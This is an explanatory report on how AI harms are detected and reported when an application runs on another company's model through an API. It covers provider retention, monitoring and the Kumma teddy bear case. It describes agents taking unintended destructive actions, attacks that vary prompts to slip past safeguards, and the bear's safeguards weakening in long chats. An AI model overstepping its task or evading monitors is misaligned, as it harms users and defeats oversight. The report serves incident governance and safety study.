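# Cross-border AI incident reporting when the model provider sees only API traffic

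## What each company can see when an application runs on another company's model

AI incident reporting means telling a regulator, a company or the public that an AI system has caused harm or nearly caused it. Many AI products involve two or more companies, which makes reporting harder. One company trains a large language model and runs it on its own servers. Another company, often in a different country, builds a product that uses the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's and get answers back. If the product hurts someone, each company holds some of the evidence, and usually neither witnessed the harm.

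In a hypothetical example, a software company in Lisbon builds a chatbot that answers patients' questions and books appointments, and a clinic in Porto puts it on its website. The chatbot calls a language model that an American company runs in the United States. The American company is the *model provider* and the Lisbon company is the *application builder*. The clinic, which uses the finished product in its own work, is the *deployer*, and the patient is the *end user*. The application builder may get access to the model through a cloud reseller, a company such as Amazon or Google that sells access to other companies' models on its own platform. The authorities of two countries may also have an interest, though they tend to get involved late.

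### One API call, step by step

Suppose a patient types that her chest has felt tight since the morning and asks whether it can wait until Monday. Her message goes first to the builder's server, where the application adds a system prompt, which is the builder's standing instructions to the model (answer in Portuguese, never diagnose, offer an appointment). It also adds documents it has looked up, perhaps the clinic's opening hours and a leaflet on chest pain. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the application usually resends the whole conversation so far, although Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists an optional feature that holds a conversation in memory on Anthropic's side for at most an hour after its last use. The application may also attach a list of tools, which are functions the model can request, such as one that books a slot.

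The model provider receives this bundle, along with the builder's account details and the time and settings of the call. The bundle includes the patient's words but ordinarily not her name, unless it appears in the text, because the request comes from the builder's server and not from her phone. (For customers with a zero data retention contract, Anthropic rejects calls that come straight from a web browser.) A builder can choose to pass on more, and Anthropic has a feature for storing profiles of a builder's customers. But the provider has no easy way to check whether the bundle is accurate or complete. The leaflet may be five years out of date, or the application may have trimmed the conversation to save money and cut the line in which the patient mentioned a heart condition. The request would still look complete to the provider.

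The model returns text, a request to use a tool, or both, and the application decides what to do next. It may show the text unchanged, shorten it, filter it, attach a disclaimer, or discard it and show a canned reply. When tools are involved, the model provider can see even less of what happens. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent as a model plus basic components such as memory and scaffolding (the software around the model), and notes that such agents commonly act by issuing commands to tools. These commands are requests, which may not be carried out. If the model asks to book an appointment for Monday at ten, software in Portugal determines whether the booking goes into the clinic's calendar, and the model provider learns the result only if the application reports it in a later call.

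Anthropic's ready-made tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing text files also work inside the customer's environment, and the screenshots and files stay there. By contrast, its code execution tool runs code in containers and retains their data for up to 30 days. OpenAI warns that data sent to a third-party tool server falls under that third party's retention policy, so a company that nobody has thought to ask may hold some of the records.

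Then the patient reads the screen and goes to the hospital, or to bed. No API log contains that.

### Who holds what

The table sets out the usual position. Contracts and product design shift the details, sometimes a long way.

| Party | Evidence it holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and responses, for as long as the contract lets it keep them; account, timing and usage data; results of automated safety checks; the model itself and its version history; traffic from other customers | The text on the patient's screen; what the application did with a response; whether anyone came to harm |
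| Cloud reseller | Account and billing data; on some platforms, the requests and responses as well | The model's training and internal tests; the application's behaviour after the response; the harm |
| Application builder | System prompt, retrieved documents, code, tool actions, the final text on the screen, and its own logs if it keeps any | The inside of the model; similar failures at other builders; what happens after the patient closes the chat |
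| Deployer (the clinic) | Patient records, staff notes, complaints, and often the outcome for the patient | The full request that went to the model; the model's behaviour elsewhere |
| End user (the patient) | What she typed and read, any screenshots, and the injury | Everything behind the screen, often including which model it was |
| Authorities | Complaints, and whatever the other parties report or hand over | Live traffic; evidence abroad, unless someone sends it |

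The builder's row looks the fullest, but much of it depends on the builder's logs. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes request logs for its Gemini API that belong to the developer and are separate from anything Google keeps to detect abuse. Logging is on by default for one type of call, and for another type only in projects created on or after October 26, 2026. The project owner can turn it off at any time. A builder who kept no logs can't count on the model provider for a copy. Anthropic's Compliance API gives customers records of activity on their accounts, but for its developer platform the records leave out prompts and responses.

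### How long model providers keep the content

Model providers keep API content for short periods, mainly to catch customers who misuse their models. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of its classifiers (automated systems that label content). It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or a third party from harm. Some features also need to store content to work. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its main channels for calling a model, stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and conversations that a builder saves on OpenAI's servers remain until they are deleted.

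According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy, it keeps the content for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, so an investigator should not count on having the full 30 days.

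Google's data retention terms depend on where the customer buys access. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a 55-day retention period for prompts, added context and outputs in the Gemini API for developers. On Google Cloud, its platform for larger businesses, Google may log prompts when its classifiers detect suspicious activity, and then keeps them for up to 90 days in the region the customer selected. For models it calls Frontier Models, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days, inside the customer's cloud environment.

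These retention periods are better suited to detecting misuse than to studying mistakes. The classifiers flag breaches of usage policies, and Google's examples are hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. A polite but wrong answer to a patient probably triggers none of them, so the two-year exception is unlikely to preserve it. If the clinic learns of the harm six weeks later, a 30-day log will already have been deleted.

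### What zero data retention removes

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the model provider does not store the content of requests and responses. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to customers they approve. OpenAI's version excludes customer content from the abuse monitoring logs and overrides any attempt by the application to store responses. A milder option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also excludes that content from the logs but lets the builder use features that store data. Anthropic's version means the company does not store prompts or responses after it returns the answer. Customers have more to do on Google Cloud, where *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several areas in which they must take specific steps. A builder who misses one may have data retained without realizing it.

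Under these controls, OpenAI still has account data, usage statistics and billing records, and it keeps images that its scanners identify as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may hold flagged content for up to two years, regardless of the contract. Neither company's promise not to store data covers features that need storage, such as file uploads and batch jobs. In the clinic case, the provider could probably confirm that the Lisbon company's account was active that morning, but it could not produce the answer about chest pain. OpenAI also makes customers with these controls responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires.

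Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention requirement from June 9, 2026 for the most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, on every platform that offers them. The stated reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and a provider that discards each exchange immediately will miss the pattern.

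Many businesses in regulated industries found this hard to accept, and both companies have since moved towards leaving the content with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can choose whether to share more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, which keeps activity data in the customer's cloud account and sends warnings straight to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to review them.

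The newer designs change incident response because a copy of the content exists for a while, whereas under plain zero data retention it may not exist anywhere unless the builder logged it. The builder holds that copy, so the model provider, which understands the model best, has to ask for it.

OpenAI lets customers choose the region where their content is stored, but for any region outside the United States, it must first approve them for its reduced-retention controls. If the Lisbon company chooses European storage, it therefore also gives up the ordinary 30-day log. The regional storage commitment doesn't cover account and usage data, which may be stored elsewhere. Metadata will likely end up in one country and content in another, or the content won't be stored at all.

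### Cloud platforms and downloaded weights

Buying the same model through a cloud platform can change who holds the data. When Anthropic's Claude models are sold through Amazon Bedrock, or in the version that Google manages on Google Cloud, the cloud company is the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS (also sold through Amazon), on Microsoft Foundry, and for the version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages itself. So whom the clinic's lawyer should write to may depend on which of two similar-sounding Amazon products the builder bought. Even the compulsory 30-day records for Mythos-class models stay with Amazon for customers on Bedrock, and with Google for customers on Google's agent platform.

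There may also be no content log by default. Google, for example, leaves prompt logging off for models from other companies and for open models that it hosts.

Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A builder that runs such a model on its own servers sends the developer no API traffic, so the developer has no requests to search and no account to suspend. The builder takes on most of what the table lists for the model provider, except knowledge of how the developer trained the model and how it behaves for everyone else. If the builder also kept no logs, the only remaining evidence is what is on the screen and what the patient remembers of it.

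### Incidents and near misses

Whether any of this counts as an "incident" depends on the definition. The most widely used one comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an AI incident an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be of four kinds:

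- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The definition covers misuse, uses that the makers never intended, and incidents that arise from the interaction of two or more AI systems. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI *hazard*. The OECD counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions.

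Definitions of an incident differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between public databases and policy bodies. It also raises the question of whether harm caused by one model in many separate products is one incident or many, which matters a good deal for models behind an API. Laws such as the EU AI Act use their own, narrower terms.

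The OECD's distinction is more useful here because it shows what the model provider cannot see. Suppose the chatbot tells the patient that her chest symptoms can wait until Monday. If she believes it and has a heart attack on Sunday, that is an incident; if a nurse happens to read the chat and phones her in time, it is a near miss. The request and response are identical in both cases, so the model provider could study them for the full 30 days without learning which had happened. The clinic would know, but it could not tell whether the model gives the same advice to patients elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that signals of an incident are scattered across companies. In this case, no company sees both the harm and how the model behaves across different customers.

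## Detecting harm from inside and outside the application

A model provider has to look for harm in API traffic, while the people who learn what an answer led to are outside its systems and have to report it to someone. Automated screening tends to be better than complaints at catching people who misuse a model, but worse at revealing the model's mistakes.

### How model providers screen calls

Screening begins while the model is still answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers built from Claude models, several of which can run at once, each checking for a specific type of policy violation. If a classifier's output suggests that a user is trying to produce malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the model from answering. These checks have to use little compute because they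 run over trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With GPT-5, OpenAI added a check that sorts requests by risk. For a user who may be breaking its policies, OpenAI can hold back the start of an answer while it runs further checks, and if the answer fails them, the user receives nothing.

Flagged calls may then go to slower review. Sidhu and colleagues describe classifiers that spend more time and computing power on flagged exchanges, and monitors that periodically search aggregated logs for failures the fast checks missed. People sometimes review flagged calls too. At Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, authorised employees can read flagged prompts and responses and confirm or correct the classifier's label.

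Some misuse is visible only across many calls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an honest system administrator. To find such patterns, Microsoft considers how often a customer's prompts and responses contain harmful content, and how severe it is. Anthropic uses software that summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of trouble across the account, a technique it calls hierarchical summarisation. The company also compares account activity with typical usage and follows hacker forums for leads. Providers have used methods like these to uncover organised misuse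 campaigns.

Nearly all of this screening targets users who mean harm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an exception, a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of AI agents for signs that an agent has misread its instructions when the stakes are high, such as when it transfers sensitive data or makes destructive changes. If a patient asked the Lisbon company's chatbot to cancel one appointment and it cancelled the whole morning's, OpenAI could send the builder an alert. OpenAI's *Safety*, the reference page for these alerts, says they include the request and response IDs and one of four categories, such as potentially unintended destructive activity. The reason field is empty for customers with zero data retention, though OpenAI sometimes supplies a temporary explanation.

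The review runs after the event, so the appointments may already be gone. OpenAI warns that the review can miss problems and flag legitimate work. It also doesn't cover any calls made through Chat Completions, an older OpenAI API that many applications still use, and a builder who chose that API for convenience may not know this.

### Telling one user from another

Every patient who uses the Lisbon chatbot reaches the model provider through the same account. If one visitor asks the chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the provider can trace the request to the Lisbon company's account, but closing that account would cut off all the patients. OpenAI therefore asks builders to send a *safety identifier* with each request, a string that stays the same for one end user. The builder creates it by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, using a function that always turns the same input into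 the same string and is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then link one person's calls and block only that person, without receiving a name.

The scheme depends on the builder's cooperation. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them, and its *Safety best practices* lets builders send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. On a clinic's public website, that probably means a new identifier for each visit, so a returning patient looks like a new user. Identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs unless the builder sends the same value to each.

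In *API Safeguards Tools*, Anthropic lets builders choose whether to pass on user IDs and asks them to hash any they send. Microsoft offers Azure customers a report on potentially abusive users, which works only as well as the user information those customers send with their calls. Any intermediary between the builder and the model provider must forward the identifier too. Vercel, whose gateway gives builders access to several companies' models, has a setting for this.

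### Ten harmful calls among ten million

Harmful calls are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 10 million calls a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which comes to 9 harmful calls and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
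|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 | 9,999,990 |

A flagged call then has a 9 in 10,009 chance of being harmful, or about 0.09%. If a reviewer needs two minutes per call, one day's flags take 334 hours to read, which is a full working day for 42 people. A classifier that caught every harmful call would find only one more, and reviewers would still have to read the 10,000 false alarms. When an event is rare enough, false alarms far outnumber true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

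A second, slower classifier helps a lot. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 8 harmful calls and 100 harmless ones, which a small team could read in a morning. But this holds only if the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first, and both may well wrongly flag a toxicologist's question about lethal doses.

Account-level patterns help even more, provided the misuse repeats. Say the 10 million calls come from 10,000 accounts that make 1,000 calls each. An innocent account then gets one false flag a day on average. If false flags fall at random, the chance that a given innocent account gets nine or more in a day is about one in a million. An attacker who makes all ten harmful calls from one account stands out immediately. Now suppose instead that ten patients at ten different clinics each get one dangerous answer. Each clinic's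 account shows one flag more than usual, which is well within the daily noise. (False flags do not really fall at random, of course. A pharmacy's account would probably collect dozens.)

Providers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they flag a call, but then they miss more of the ten. Sidhu and colleagues expect this trade-off to get harder as AI systems and their monitors grow. False alarms also burden customers. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes getting a warning for what they consider normal software work. The reply to their appeal did not identify the prompt that triggered the warning, so they did not know what to change.

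### Harms that leave no mark in the text

The invented numbers were optimistic, because a harmful call often looks the same as a harmless one. For someone with chest pain, "This can wait until Monday" may be sound advice if they are a healthy 25-year-old who spent Saturday moving furniture, but dangerous if they are 60 and have a heart condition. To tell the two cases apart, a classifier would need facts that the patient may never have typed, and it would have to judge the medicine better than the model that wrote the answer. The blocks on individual identifiers that OpenAI currently describes are for risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, not mistaken medical advice.

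The application can also cause harm after the model has finished. Suppose the model writes that a patient should call an ambulance if the pain spreads to her arm, and otherwise see a doctor on Monday. The builder's software shortens this to fit a phone screen, and the patient reads "See a doctor on Monday." The provider can't detect the problem by screening its log, which contains the model's original, careful answer. A provider may also flag a dangerous response that the builder's filter discarded before anyone read it.

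Other harms are visible only across many cases. If a bank uses a model to help assess loan applications, each explanation may seem reasonable even while the bank turns down women more often than men with the same finances. The model provider may have neither the applicants' sex nor the bank's final decisions. Sidhu and colleagues argue that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, leaving detection entirely to the people affected. That seems too hopeful here, because a woman who is refused a loan sees only her own refusal. Finding the pattern takes a researcher, journalist or regulator with access to many files.

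### How often people notice first

There is some evidence on how much automated monitoring misses, though it concerns technical failures more than injuries. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with the same number from other cloud services. People, mainly engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, and automated monitors detected the rest. For the other cloud services, people reported 13.7%. Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated coverage.

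Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Almost half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of cloud service, and the monitors were less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 for the other services. Such monitors measure things that are easy to count. One example in the paper raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. That monitor would treat a fluent but wrong answer as a successful call, and Chen and colleagues note that users often identified and reported invalid output.

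The 38.3% does not measure the share of AI harm that people report. The researchers hand-labelled a smaller set of high-severity incidents and classed 49.8% as degraded performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and only 14.5% as invalid output. That last group includes malfunctions of the content filters, which sometimes let harmful material through and sometimes blocked valid prompts. The data end in early 2024 and all come from one company, and Chen and colleagues caution that its incidents may not represent other providers'. The records also omit any incident that nobody noticed. The human share is probably much higher for mistaken medical advice, since monitors are good at detecting slow or failed calls rather than wrong answers.

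In the study, 11.0% of the AI incidents that monitors raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other cloud services. The 11.0% is far below the 99.9% in the invented example above, because harmful calls are rarer and harder to measure than service failures. The false-alarm rate was lower for AI incidents that people reported (6.6%), but those reports were harder to route. Microsoft had to reassign 14.3% of them to another team, compared with 9.3% of the monitors' reports, and took longer to fix the problems, even though the reports only had to move between teams inside one company.

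### From a complaint to the model provider

Each party outside the model provider notices something different. The builder can compare the model's response with the text on the screen, and may see a run of bad ratings after an update. Staff at the clinic may read a worrying chat, or realise that three patients this month sought care late because a chatbot reassured them. The patient knows what she read and what happened to her, but she may not connect the two, especially while dealing with an emergency such as a heart attack.

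Journalists can gather cases from people who don't know each other and put the same questions to every company involved. Testers don't need a victim, because they can buy the product, ask it awkward questions and record the answers, as consumer testers did with an AI teddy bear called Kumma. Such a test can show that a product gives dangerous answers, but not how many people have acted on one.

The model provider usually learns of any of this only if somebody passes it on. The patient complains to the clinic, the clinic contacts the Lisbon company, and the company writes to the provider if it suspects the model. OpenAI advises builders to give users an easy way to report problems, such as an email address or a ticket form, and to have a person monitor it. It directs builders who notice a safety or security issue to its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program. Anthropic's *Safeguards*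 help pages cover reports about content from Claude, public vulnerability reports and a bug bounty for model safety, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic also has an email address for user safety.

Several of these channels come from computer security, where a skilled researcher finds a flaw and explains how to reproduce it. They work badly for a patient's daughter, who has no account with the model provider and often can't tell which company that is. Even if she finds the right address, "your chatbot told my mother to wait" gives the provider nothing to search for. The builder can make her complaint searchable, provided it followed Anthropic's advice to store the ID linked with each API call. The most useful complaints are therefore likely to be ones the builder has already investigated, and these will reach the provider late, if the builder sends them at all.

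The companies' published policies contain little about this route. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and recorded which monitoring practices each one describes:

| Practice | Developers that clearly describe it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 |
| Downstream attribution | 2 |

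The two developers in the last row are Microsoft and NVIDIA. Microsoft sells tools that customers can use to monitor their own applications. NVIDIA watermarks its models' outputs so that other people can recognise where the material came from. Neither measure would alert the model's maker that a patient in Porto had been harmed.

The survey covers what companies put in their frameworks, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that it does not reflect everything they do internally. It can also miss what they say publicly elsewhere. For instance, Anthropic has no mark for monitoring users, although *Building safeguards for Claude* describes its account-level analysis at some length. Still, nine of the eleven frameworks do not mention downstream attribution at all.

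### The privacy objection to more monitoring

Model providers could respond to these gaps by keeping and reading more traffic, but the patient described her symptoms to a clinic in Porto and probably never imagined that an employee of an American software company might read them. OpenAI similarly argues on behalf of its business customers that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. Customers in regulated industries told Anthropic that any human review of flagged conversations must be done by their own staff, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

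In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business, but judged it essential. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers open retained conversations, for example after an automated flag, and logs each access in a record they can't alter. Microsoft's reviewers for Azure OpenAI resources in the European Economic Area are located there, and Microsoft does no human review for customers approved for modified abuse monitoring.

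Anthropic and OpenAI both put conditions on zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get temporary zero data retention on its Fable models for their own internal business applications, which would probably exclude a chatbot for patients. Real-time classifiers still run on all that traffic. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models, after written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag.

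The usual reply to the privacy objection is that monitoring doesn't require anyone to read identifiable conversations. Anthropic groups conversations into broad topic clusters to study how people use Claude. Hashed identifiers let a provider follow one user without knowing their name, and the newer designs from both companies leave the content with the customer. Chan and colleagues similarly propose linking an AI agent's actions to a legal identity, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. Only authorised parties could look up the identity, for instance to take legal action.

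For deliberate misuse, this reply is mostly right. A provider can stop a hacker without knowing their name if it can recognise a repeated pattern and has something to block. But pseudonyms protect people less than they seem to. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. If the builder hashes email addresses without first adding a secret value, anyone with a list of addresses can hash them and look for matches. A patient may also type her own name into the chat.

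A topic cluster might show that thousands of people ask about chest pain, but it can't reveal mistakes, such as one of them getting bad advice and believing it. A reviewer who read that person's whole conversation would probably not find out either, so reading more traffic would intrude on many patients and find few of these harms. A better reason to keep conversations is that someone will need the relevant one once a patient complains. The builder or the clinic could keep a copy for this, which would expose the patient less than keeping one on the model provider's servers.

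## How harm is stopped: the Kumma teddy bear

In November 2025, FoloToy and OpenAI tried at about the same time to stop a talking teddy bear called Kumma from giving more harmful answers. FoloToy, which is based in Singapore, sold the bear for $99, and it shipped from China. It ran on a model from OpenAI, in the United States. Families bought the bear directly, so the case has an application builder, a model provider and end users, but no deployer between the builder and the families.

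### What the testers did and found

The case began with a test by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, which published its results on 13 November 2025. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, but one could not stay online long enough to use. They asked the other three where to find knives, guns, matches, pills and plastic bags, and brought up sex, drugs and violence. They did this at the start of a conversation and again during chats of ten minutes to an hour, because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem in its own models in August 2025.

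Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model on a web page. With GPT-4o, the bear told the testers where people usually keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes added that they should ask an adult. Early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information about mature subjects and then change the topic, but in longer chats it explained sexual practices in detail. The testers had introduced the subject, in one chat by mentioning "kink" after a discussion of Peppa Pig, but the bear itself brought up role play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

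The testers had switched the bear to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, when it explained how to hold and strike a match. Some press coverage confused this model with OpenAI's GPT-4o. For example, Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* credits Mistral with the advice on finding knives and pills, which PIRG's report attributes to GPT-4o. The confusion matters because OpenAI could cut off its own model but not Mistral's.

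The model was only part of the problem. Curio's stuffed rocket, another toy in the test, may also use an OpenAI model, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data. The rocket refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits even in long chats. That suggests the builder's own safeguards explain much of the difference between the toys, although Murray and colleagues could not establish which model the rocket used.

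The testers, all adults, consulted experts in child development but did not test the toys with children. They thought a child was unlikely to ask about sex in the way they had. The bear's answers varied from one session to the next, so the published ones are a sample. The test showed that the bear could behave this way, but not that it had harmed a child, so the behavior counts as a hazard in the OECD's terms. If a child did hear something similar, the parents could easily have missed it, because FoloToy gave them no record of conversations.

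### Two weeks in November

On 14 November PIRG announced that OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, as CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* reported. OpenAI cited its policies against exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18. Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension.

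OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, but the suspension came one day after the report, so OpenAI probably acted on PIRG's findings rather than on its own monitoring. An explanation of role play could be acceptable in an adult's chat, and the model provider might not know that a teddy bear was giving it unless the builder's system prompt mentioned a toy or a child.

Futurism reported that FoloToy first planned to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause as a choice and "not a regulatory requirement". Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* suggests that the reasons might be more complicated, since OpenAI had revoked the company's access. Both accounts could be true, because a toy is hard to sell once its default model stops working.

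On Monday 24 November (already Tuesday in Singapore), FoloToy announced that it had finished a week of review and begun to restore sales. By that Thursday, two weeks after PIRG's report, Kumma was back on sale at the old price.

FoloToy says it tightened the limits on topics and strengthened its rules on age-appropriate content. It enforces these safeguards through its own cloud system, where owners can't change them. When PIRG retested Kumma in December, the bear no longer explained matches or kink, and PIRG called it "better behaved". The retest is decent evidence that FoloToy had fixed the published failures, but weaker evidence about the bear's other behavior, because FoloToy knew which questions had caused trouble.

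### Which model ran the bear afterwards

Reporters gave three different answers in the same week about which model the bear used once it was back on sale. The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) and MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* both found that FoloToy's website now named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* quoted a line on the website that still credited GPT-4o. Landymore saw two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on the page where owners choose a model, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently lifted the suspension. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed this.

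The three reports don't necessarily conflict, because Kumma never depended on one model. FoloToy wrote in December that its toys do not rely on any single provider by default. And Coze is a platform for building chatbots, so its name does not identify the model underneath.

In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, which covers PIRG's report of that month, gives three possible explanations: the advertisement was false, FoloToy had opened a new account under another name, or it was using one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes. FoloToy might also have gone through a reseller. The best-supported conclusion is that FoloToy named Coze as the relaunched bear's chatbot and listed GPT-5.1 as an option. Nobody has publicly shown that an OpenAI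 model answered through the bear after the suspension.

Parents can't tell which model the toy uses by talking to it. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter in which 67 organisations and 42 individuals complained to FoloToy and five other toy makers that the companies do not disclose enough about the models they use.

### What each party can do

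The table lists the main ways to stop a harmful product, with the timing from the Kumma case where there is one.

| Measure | Who can take it | How fast | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one end user | Model provider, if the builder sends identifiers | Almost at once | A fault that affects every user |
| Suspend the builder's account | Model provider | One day after PIRG's report | The same product on another model; other products on the same model |
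| Change the model, instructions or filters | Application builder | Minutes for a small change; FoloToy's review took a week | Failures that nobody has tested for |
| Stop sales | Application builder or shops | Within days for FoloToy | Products that people already own |
| Recall the product or warn the public | Consumer authority, usually with the company's cooperation | Depends on how willing the company is | Products whose owners never hear about it |
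| Seek a court order | A regulator or other party with legal standing | Depends on the court | Sellers outside the court's reach |

FoloToy's sales pause did not affect the bears already in people's homes. It is unclear whether those bears went silent when OpenAI cut off FoloToy's account or whether they switched to another model. The later changes to FoloToy's cloud system probably reached them. A company can repair a talking toy overnight from another continent, whereas a toy with lead paint stays dangerous until someone takes it away. The company can loosen the filters just as easily, and PIRG's December result would then no longer hold.

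OpenAI's suspension was faster but covered only one customer. PIRG's December follow-up found similar behaviour in a toy bunny from another company, Alilo. In January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested several other AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. That figure covers answers to testers, not ordinary play, but it suggests the problem was wider than one bear. To protect children across many products, a model provider would have to change the model or the rules for everyone who builds for children.

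### Recall, and which authorities knew

Recall is a poor fit for a toy that says the wrong thing. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission cannot automatically order a recall, and Murray and colleagues note that virtually all recalls are voluntary, although a bill in Congress could change this. If a company refuses, the commission can warn the public. It also works with customs officers to stop unsafe imports, and it issued 498 violation notices for toys in roughly the first half of 2025. Those notices are for breaches of mandatory standards, such as limits on lead or rules on choking hazards from small parts. A conversation about knives doesn't obviously breach any of them. Recalled toys can also remain on sale. Selling them is illegal, but PIRG bought some again in 2025.

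In their public statements, OpenAI and FoloToy mention no report to any authority in Singapore, the United States or elsewhere. After the publicity, US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to six toy makers, including FoloToy, on 16 December about their safeguards (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025). After FoloToy replied, the senators sent a second letter, dated 11 February, asking why its safeguards had failed and how it had updated them (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). They also asked whether TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that FoloToy had said it worked with, had ever tested an AI product before.

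These letters could embarrass FoloToy but could not take Kumma off the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, has stronger tools. In March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand urged it to act against companies that market AI toys deceptively. Their letter suggests a preliminary injunction, a court order that would halt the marketing while a case is pending (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). When they sent it, Kumma had been back on sale for more than three months.

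### How a suspended builder finds another model

When a model provider suspends a builder's account, the builder still has customers, so it has a strong incentive to connect its product to another provider's model. FoloToy already offered several models. Other builders can switch through a gateway such as Vercel's. The new provider sees a new paying customer and won't know about the suspension unless someone tells it.

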